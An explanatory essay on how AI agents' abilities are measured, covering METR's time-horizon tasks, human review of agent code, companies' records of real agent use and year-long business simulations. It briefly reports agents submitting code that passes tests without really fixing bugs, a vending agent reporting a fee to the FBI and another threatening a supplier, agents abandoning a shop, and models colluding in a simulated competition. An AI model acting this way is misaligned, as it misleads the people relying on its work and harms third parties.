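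Changes that make a task messier for people may not make it messier for an agent. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents and gave the files and folders meaningless names. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, which by METR's formula should have made the task harder for o1. But o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, the question contained the phrase "the AR report", so o1 often searched for those words, found nothing (the document was called the ARA report) and guessed. In the scrambled version, the instructions were only to look through the files, so o1 searched more widely.

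### When people mark the work

In the study's small test on METR's own software, METR gave five real problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The software's maintainers scored each solution as though deciding whether to merge it (accept it into the project). A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first and 0 if it needed rethinking.

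The easiest task was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, but the agents failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. Outside contractors also struggled with METR's software, and often had to look up the tools the project used. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with how the project's parts fitted together.

In a 2025 study, METR compared automatic tests with human review and found that agents produced code that passed the tests but wasn't fit to merge. METR now warns that its time-horizon tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents score lower when people judge the result as a whole.

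In 2026, METR asked maintainers to review agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark drawn from large open-source projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Some broke unrelated code, some ignored the project's conventions and some didn't really fix the bug. Better tests could catch the broken code and the failed fixes, but they could check conventions only after someone had written them down.

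If reviewers rejected half of the invented agent's passes at every task length, its success rate on 15-minute tasks would fall from 90% to 45%, and its 50% time horizon would fall from two hours to about 12 minutes.

However, this would be unfair to the agent unless people's solutions went through the same review. On one of METR's own problems, a contractor worked for almost two hours and the maintainers scored the result 0.25. In practice, people also get a second chance, because a maintainer sends back comments, the programmer makes changes, and the maintainer accepts the second version. An agent whose first attempt fails review might do just as well after a round of comments.

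A fixed rejection rate would also not change the growth trend. Kwa and colleagues compared the effects of shorter horizons and slower growth, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. If all horizons were really half as long, the first agent with a one-month horizon would arrive about seven months later. If horizons took twice as long to double, it would arrive nearly five years later. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold drop from two hours to 12 minutes would delay it by about two years. Human review would change the forecasts much more if agents were learning to pass tests faster than to satisfy reviewers.

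### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, goes further by including work that depends on judgment throughout. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

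The zero on the first task would be easier to interpret if we had a human score to compare it with. Designing a good evaluation is hard for people too, and METR's researchers may well reject most of each other's ideas.

A year earlier, though, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness, such as a sensible proposal that still needs a lot of work. Either way, models seem to have got better at a task that no program can mark. But two verbal grades a year apart can't show how fast they are improving, or whether they are improving as fast as they are at coding.

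Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty is the labour of scoring. Six runs on each of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite make 1,368 runs per agent. When maintainers scored solutions to METR's own software problems, they took an average of three and a half minutes per solution. At that speed, one person would need about 80 hours to score one agent's runs, and a proposal for a new evaluation surely takes longer to judge than a few lines of code. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but he thinks much more work is needed.

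### Which kind of mess does the harm

A messiness score can't show which features of a task cause agents to fail, because each feature adds one point. For example, a task gets one point if the agent doesn't know how its work will be scored, and one point if the agent can't undo its mistakes. The individual failures METR describes are more informative, although most of them involve models from 2024 and early 2025.

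Models seem to be getting better at handling vague instructions, at least when a sensible reader would know what was meant. When METR asked models about the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o looked for the tallest building completed that year, while the later o1-preview understood that the building could be older. But sometimes the person giving the instruction hasn't decided what they want. An owner who says "Keep the shop running" may not have decided how much profit they would give up to keep a loyal customer, so the agent can't find the answer by understanding the instruction better. It has to ask, or learn from the owner's feedback on its earlier decisions.

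A lack of feedback hurt agents more obviously. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked agents to identify a hidden mathematical function when they had reason to limit how often they tested it. Without a check they could use freely, agents often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. They had also come to rely on errors to find their mistakes. When a task involved an unfamiliar programming interface and the instructions mentioned a manual, agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after a guess failed. This works reasonably well in programming, where a wrong command produces an error message at once. But a shop agent that guesses wrong about the owner's refund policy gets no error message, and a customer who is refunded too much is unlikely to report the mistake.

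Unwritten standards are a separate problem, since an agent can get plenty of feedback on whether its code runs without learning whether the maintainers will like it. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. Their example is a programmer who knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

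Newcomers lack context at first and acquire it over time. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an agent with a one-month time horizon might do the same, because new employees tend to become useful after about a month. If that is right, missing context will eventually stop being a problem as time horizons grow, though METR's tasks can't show whether agents learn this way.

The 2025 tasks offer hardly any evidence about how agents handle scarce resources or other people. Few of them required careful use of a limited resource, few penalized a single mistake, and none involved another autonomous agent. METR expected other agents to make work harder, because one has to predict what they will do and a single blunder can be decisive, as in chess. An agent running a shop, for example, might face a supplier who notices that it always accepts the first quote.

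Agents also do worse on these tasks because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so every attempt must be graded. A program can test code or check a mathematical answer in seconds, and Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and maths. The method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

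If training is the main cause, models should be weaker at judgment than people who code about as well as they do. METR's November 2026 results fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that judgment is difficult. Some weaknesses have other causes. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer visually than on software tasks, and poor perception explains at least part of that gap. Agents also struggle with some kinds of coding. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing certain specialised software.

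Benchmarks, like training, favor clear-cut tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automated scoring selects for them. A model's gains on a benchmark may therefore partly reflect practice at such tasks.

### Witkin's criticism and METR's replies

No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks. Nathan Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result, because those tasks better represent what software engineers do. He credits METR for listing the differences between its tasks and real ones, but thinks we can learn almost nothing from the time-horizon chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

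METR replies that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, so allowing for messiness would change the level of the chart more than its slope. Witkin's 30% partly reflects length, because messier tasks are usually longer. On the messier tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points, so they must have reached at least 40% by May 2025. But METR's reply covers only tasks with messiness scores up to 8. Similar progress at scores of 2 and 5 is weak evidence about work that scores 12, and Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks that would have to be automated to replace software engineers.

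Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. He traced 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in METR's study and found that 11 had public solutions, while another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that has memorised an answer looks more capable than it is. METR's best evidence against memorisation comes from problems in its own software, which no model could have seen. The time contractors took on these problems predicted the agents' success fairly well. But METR tested only three models on five problems, so the result can't rule out a fair amount of memorising on other tasks.

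Witkin objects to the human times because METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. Slow work would make tasks look longer and so inflate the time horizons. But by Witkin's own account, the contracts also included bonuses. Anyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on that task, and the fastest person got another bonus at the full rate. On a task that averages two hours, somebody on $80 an hour could earn an extra $80 by taking an hour longer, but would risk losing the $160 bonus for being the fastest. They could also spend that hour on another task at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that contractors had a reason to guess or give up early so they could start a more profitable task.

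*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that time horizons are sensitive to METR's figures for how long tasks take people. If those figures were all wrong by about as much as people's times typically differ from each other, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every test.

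METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this has not been tested. If so, their speed would make the longest tasks look shorter than they would be for an average professional. Recent models' time horizons would then be too low relative to those of older models, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. This would be the opposite of the error Witkin has in mind.

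His complaint about pay therefore casts little doubt on the trend, but his complaint about realism is harder to answer. METR partly conceded it in 2026, when its additions included the longer and more open-ended work that the original tasks left out.

### Late and mixed signals in a role

A role can make feedback so slow and noisy that even a careful agent can't learn from it. Suppose a shop takes $5,000 in an average week, and takings typically vary by $600 from week to week for reasons that have nothing to do with prices. A price rise brings in 3% more, or $150 a week. To see this, the owner compares average takings over *n* weeks before the change and *n* weeks after it. The typical error in that comparison is

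$600 × √(2/*n*)

The extra $150 is twice the typical error only when *n* is 128, which means nearly two and a half years on each side of the change. The comparison also assumes that no rival opens across the road during that time. A change of 10% would show up after 12 weeks. By contrast, a coding agent can find out in seconds whether its program passes a test, and can try again 50 times in a morning.

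The owner could give the agent a faster signal, but that risks rewarding the wrong thing. An agent that aims for weekly revenue can raise it by selling stock below cost, and one that aims for this month's profit can raise it by putting off restocking. METR's list includes this problem under implicit purpose. It gets worse in an ongoing role, where the harm may appear long after the agent has scored well.

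Judging the work in person avoids some of this, but the judge has to know the business. When METR's maintainers scored the same solutions to its software problems, their scores had correlations of 88 to 91%. Contractors' scores agreed much less, at 50 to 60%, and the contractors took more than twice as long over each solution. A stranger assessing the shop agent would probably have the same difficulty with the owner's unwritten preferences.

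Reviewing can also use up the time the agent saves. METR's maintainers spent an average of three and a half minutes reviewing each solution, yet they could fix three of the problems themselves in about five minutes. A shop owner who reads every reply before it goes to a customer may do nearly as much work as one who writes them.

The owner might check only a sample, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of the agent's error rate, just as it does of a 99% horizon. If the owner checks 30 of the month's 300 tasks, they will find no mistakes in about 55% of months when the agent gets 98% of tasks right, and in about 29% of months when it makes twice as many mistakes.

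## What companies' records of real work show

An owner who checks 30 tasks a month learns little about an agent's error rate, but a company whose staff use agents all day has far more records to learn from. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published figures from such records. The requests came from people who wanted the work done, so they involve the unstated preferences and unfamiliar surroundings that METR's tasks mostly lack. But the results are harder to interpret because nobody designed the requests as a test.

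### How OpenAI scores its researchers' requests

OpenAI described its method in September 2026. It uses tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents during their work. An agentic AI classifier judges whether each attempt succeeded. As a proxy for a task's difficulty, OpenAI uses an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times real people where it can.

OpenAI's results leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 40 of 100 requests clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain cases probably include much of the work that is hardest to verify, so the records may share some of the benchmarks' bias toward clear-cut tasks.

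The September figures counted a task as a success even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI instead reported how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
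| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of this improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate rather than from better agents, a possibility OpenAI warned about, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes can shift the overall success rate because rates range from 25% for code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

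If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and code that runs finished models, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to four-fifths of the requests, the rate would rise to 68% with no change in the agents. A shift like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September post names technical help and monitoring as uses that grew notably between January and August. But according to the same post, researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

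Finished work can also contain mistakes that a classifier misses. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers complained of low-quality output that needed close review before anyone used it at a larger scale. Yet in one internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if someone checks its work.

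### Google's chart and Naam's comparison

Google released comparable data with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for real-world coding and enterprise knowledge work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist Ramez Naam describes a chart of success by task length inside Google, much like OpenAI's but for a single period. By his reading of the two companies' data, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

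Naam raised OpenAI's value above what the company's own data showed, to allow for failures that weren't the agent's fault. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break.

He then compared both values with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a general score for AI models. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five extra points on the index, so he could convert a newer model's score into a predicted horizon. The predictions were 33 times longer than the value from OpenAI's records and 41 times longer than the value from Google's.

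| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon from real requests | 16 min | 9 min |
| Prediction from benchmarks | 33 times longer, or about 9 h | 41 times longer, or about 6 h |
| Gap if insiders work ten times faster | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| Gap from Claude Mythos Preview's measured 4 h | 15 times | 27 times |

Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and about how fast it is improving. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also cautious about the pace, finding no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although agents are automating some parts of it.

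### How much of the gap is real

The most important complication is that the companies may have timed people who know their projects well, while METR times people who are new to a project. Naam mentions estimates that experts could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times describe its own engineers, work that takes them 16 minutes could take the people METR times more than two and a half hours, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about three.

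METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. Correcting for that difference would reduce the gap for OpenAI to between two and seven times. But the correction is valid only if OpenAI estimated how long an insider would take, and its September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the estimates are for a competent outsider, no correction is needed and the gap remains as large as Naam claims.

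The benchmark predictions are also uncertain because they extend a relationship between two scores to models beyond the ones used to find it. But this uncertainty can hardly account for the whole gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so by Naam's rule of thumb the index would have to be off by about 25 points to explain it. The gap is also large without extrapolation. Naam gives four hours as the 80% horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the value for OpenAI and 27 times the value for Google. These comparisons involve different models, but they suggest the extrapolation accounts for perhaps half of the gap at OpenAI and less at Google.

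The work researchers delegate may also be harder or vaguer than METR's tasks. Naam's adjustment accounts for requests that nobody could have completed, but not for ones that are merely awkward. An engineer might fix a simple ten-minute problem personally and give an agent one that looks tedious or obscure. That would lower the agents' success rate on short tasks, which matters most for the 80% horizon. But people also learn what agents can't do and stop asking for it, which would raise the success rate. A company could test for these effects by giving agents a random sample of its work, including tasks that staff would normally do themselves.

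The gap is still real. If real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks, a shop owner's requests probably will be too, and an agent that handles only clear ones will disappoint the owner. But the gap may mean that agents are about as capable as METR reports at the work it tests, but much less reliable at the work people actually give them.

Naam's choice of 80% success also affects the result. In OpenAI's October figures, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so the 50% horizon is somewhere near two hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to the published percentages gives a rough estimate of the 50% and 80% horizons. The fit treats each percentage as the success rate at the logarithmic midpoint of its time range, which is about two hours and 50 minutes for tasks lasting two to four hours.

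| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 51 min | about 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The October value at 80% happens to match Naam's adjusted figure, but it is uncertain. It comes from extending a line through two points to tasks much shorter than those at either point, and the rounding of OpenAI's percentages alone could put it anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes. The 50% horizon is more certain, since the same rounding could only put it between roughly two hours and two hours and 20 minutes.

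The difference matters for Naam's second claim, that agents are improving much more slowly in real work than forecasts predict. Using OpenAI's monthly data, he finds that the company's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in either METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project in which agents would be doing months-long software tasks by now. The rough calculation here also shows little growth at 80%. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's long-run trend and may be a little faster.

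The curve became flatter. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks, while their failures on short ones may have persisted. So Naam's warning is right for anyone who needs high reliability, such as a shop owner, but less convincing as evidence that progress on real work has been slow. Changes in what researchers delegate could have distorted both growth rates.

Richard Hanania cites Naam's comparison in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had argued that exponential trends in METR's horizons and other measures imply very short timelines. Naam credits the AI 2027 forecasters with recognising that real work could differ considerably from METR's tasks. But he calculates that their scenario overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold, much more than an expert's tenfold advantage in speed would explain.

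### How long agents run between human turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in real use before it stops. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat, which Anthropic suggests may be because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

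Anthropic warns against comparing these 45 minutes with the nearly five hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated how long the work would take a human, not how long the model runs. Users can also interrupt Claude Code, while METR's agents work without users. A short turn may only mean that the user asked for something small.

Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when new models came out. This suggests that something besides ability limits the length of a turn, such as trust or the size of people's requests. But the trend doesn't show that agents would succeed if users left them alone longer. Anthropic has stronger evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled,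 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Naam thinks agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks, while Anthropic thinks people use them too cautiously. Both could be right, since an agent might often fail at vague requests while its users watch it too closely on clear ones.

### What interruptions say about an agent

Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. But experienced users also let the agent act without their approval for each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

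Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner approves every action in advance and has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. The number of interruptions therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. For example, a shop owner who stops reading the agent's emails will interrupt less, even if the emails are getting worse.

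Counting every interruption as a failure would understate the agent's performance. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally.

The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason, accounting for 35% of these stops, was to let the user choose between approaches. In a shop, it might ask whether to refund a customer or send a replacement. An agent that can't decide such things without the owner isn't yet managing the shop, though asking is often sensible.

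### Requests from people who keep the role

These records are closer to ordinary work because the people who made the requests cared about the results and the agents worked with real code and tools. In nearly every case, though, a person had already decided what needed doing. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts it, the agents "take on bounded pieces of the workload".

OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of that output. People set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to continue. When a researcher asks an agent to repair the previous day's experiment, the agent doesn't need to remember why the experiment mattered, because the researcher does.

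Longer running times don't change this. By October, agents at OpenAI did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5 in May. That is about 46 hours of work a day, so several agents must have been running in parallel. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four at once, iXBT reports. A shop owner could likewise have one agent answer emails while others check invoices and compare suppliers, but the owner might still be the only one who knows whether the shop is doing well.

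The records also contain only work somebody requested. If an OpenAI researcher and an agent both overlook a problem, there is no task for the classifier to mark as a failure.

Some agents do have standing duties. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. The more autonomous actions included routinely checking the health of computer systems and watching an inbox to alert staff to urgent messages. These duties are much closer to running a shop than a coding request is. But Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from these agents into sessions, so it studied each action in isolation. It could see an agent check a shop's inbox, for example, but not whether the agent later dealt with a complaint it found there.

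## What year-long business simulations show

Anthropic could not follow other companies' agents from one action to the next. In a simulated business, researchers can record every decision an agent makes over a year and how the inventory and money change afterwards. They can also run the same agent several times and compare the results. However, the simulation's designers have to invent the customers and suppliers and decide when the simulation ends.

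### The first vending machine

In February 2025, Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early simulation of this kind. It gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find wholesalers with a search engine, email them orders, set prices and keep the machine full. It couldn't stock products or collect cash itself, so it instructed a second agent to do both.

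Software calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of storage. A run stopped after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played once, for five hours.

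| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | (one run) | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |

On average, Sonnet earned more than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model, on average, stopped selling before its run ended.

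The breakdowns usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. On the morning of the date a supplier had estimated, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived and tried to restock. They often came later in the day, so restocking failed. A person could have checked again in the afternoon, but in its shortest run Sonnet decided that the business had collapsed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for its goods once, too early, and then sent daily threats to a supplier that had delivered them. An o3-mini agent began describing its actions instead of calling its tools, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

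Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because their memory was full. For nine models, they compared the average day the memory filled up with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167. This result depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model the same figures give a correlation of 0.81. Even the higher correlation would be hard to interpret, because an agent that writes little each day will probably reach both points later.

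Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled, so a full memory can't have made it stop. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, though a detail that had dropped out of its memory could still have caused trouble weeks later. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. These results and the logs suggest that many agents failed because they misread their situation and didn't check it again.

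### A full year with difficult suppliers

Each run of Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a sale, deliveries may be late or fail, and customers ask for refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and the context window holds 69,000 tokens. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

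Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, the highest in a test that also included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The article describes competing machines, as in a version of the test called Vending-Bench Arena. If the figure comes from that version, it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

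A newer model doesn't always earn more. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. At its maximum effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the scaffold had to compact its context more than twice as often. Thinking more about each decision can therefore leave an agent with a poorer record of earlier ones, although the article's figures don't prove that this lowered the score.

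Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, nearly eight times the result for Opus 4.6. It calculated this figure rather than taking it from a person's run of the machine. Andon Labs took the most profitable product that models had found in the first runs and assumed a good player could get it from suppliers at half price. It allowed about 60 days to work out the best mix of products from the sales data, then counted a little over $200 a day for the remaining 300 days or so.

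People often repeat the estimate as though it were a human result. For example, Epoch AI correctly attributes it to Andon Labs, but then concludes that the top models "capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". The only person in the 2025 study turned $500 into about $844 in an easier version of the test that covered 67 simulated days. The estimate also depends on how easily the suppliers give discounts. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object that a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that no real wholesaler would believe. A player could then reach half price by being good at persuading language models rather than at running a shop.

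### An online shop compared with people

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does have human results for a full year. It simulates an online shop using 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale marketplace and a year of demand for each. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders, it buys the product from a supplier at once, but it is paid only after delivery. Sales appear immediately, while refunds and bad reviews can take days. Both lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells.

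Each agent started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and could offer up to 50 products at a time. It could act every 12 hours, or 730 times in the year. Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes, with three runs of each combination, or 48 runs in total. ReAct is a simple loop, to which Hermes adds planning, code, longer-lasting memory and written procedures that the agent can revise. Three people with no experience of online selling ran the same shop, each over five days of real time. The researchers also tried a program that followed simple rules, such as replacing any product that hadn't sold for a week.

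| | Final assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Actions | Activity in quietest 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35% | 8,311 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 47% | 1,366 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40% | 4,831 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51% | 7,257 | 99% |
| Simple rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40% | 3,236 | 100% |
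| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 45% | 815 | 11% |

The last column shows, for each agent's least active month, the share of 12-hour periods in which it did anything. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, finished with 27.3% of the human average. The simple rules did better than six of the 16 combinations.

The people earned more than the agents because they sold far more, at a lower margin. They were no more careful. About one in eight of their orders went wrong, which is typical of the agents too, and their average rating was no better. As their cash grew, they tried more expensive products and went back to cheaper ones when the expensive ones failed. They also changed their range to suit the season, while several agents kept buying at much the same prices all year.

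Shi and colleagues read the logs to see why agents fell behind, and found that some had gradually stopped acting. In ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68% of the periods in the first quarter of the year but only 23% in the last. One Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, although it could still have taken useful actions. It took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 periods.

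Other agents stayed active but paid attention to fewer things over time. They kept checking for trouble with suppliers but rarely reconsidered their prices or looked for new products, which a shop needs to do to keep its range from slowly going out of fashion.

Some agents also failed to act on feedback that arrived late. After a series of refunds, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 identified the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product for further observation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the affected products as they were. The people went further than the better agents by removing a popular but faulty product and then searching for a similar one to keep its customers.

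The worst errors were false beliefs that agents wrote into their own notes. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. This was wrong because each product in the simulation has its own demand. The agent followed the idea for most of the year, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. The feedback should have revealed the mistake, but the agent interpreted it by assuming the belief was true.

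The Hermes scaffold raised final assets by 53% on average and nearly tripled them for Qwen3.7-Max. But that model's three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could well be luck. The gap between the people and the agents is too wide for luck to explain, though three people are also a small sample.

### A software company and a coffee trade

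CEO-Bench gives the agent the harder job of running a start-up that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the simulation lasts 500 days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research, negotiates with large customers and reads complaints on social media. It never directly sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. Rivals improve their products, and customer tastes and the economy change. At the start of each simulated week, the scaffold deletes the agent's history except for a notes file that the agent maintains.

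Each of 16 models had three runs. In 25 of the 48 runs, the company went bankrupt.

| | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | $15.8 million | | 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
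| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

Ranking models by their best run favours models that take risks. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run put it second, but its companies in the other two runs failed around day 190. An owner with only one company would care about those runs too. Qwen3.7-Max never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost almost two-thirds of the starting money.

No model beat the simple rules, which fixed prices and concentrated on a few groups of customers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers chose the rules by trying many versions in the simulator, while the agents had to learn as they went. Still, an agent that found a fairly simple policy and kept to it would have earned more than any of the agents did with their elaborate forecasts.

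Even when Chen, Narasimhan and Liu shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more than it started with. Part of the reason may be that 50 days is too short for advertising and research to pay for themselves. Still, this is a reason not to blame every poor result in a long simulation on a failure to keep going.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers over 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. Every firm starts with $7,000. Coffee goes stale, and customers pay weeks later. The agents have to find out for themselves that one farm often delivers late or short.

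Two models did far better than the rest. Over three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average profit of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra made $14,369, compared with $5,577 for Claude Opus 5.5. A roaster following simple rules made $3,163, which was more than three of the eight models made, and one that did nothing lost $2,806.

Sonnet made its profit largely by bargaining. It offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked, while other models offered 2 to 9% less, and it paid about $4 a kilogram instead of $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues note that most of this advantage came at the farmers' expense. The roaster's profit is therefore a much better measure of how well Sonnet served its own firm than of how well it served the trade as a whole.

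### What a final balance hides

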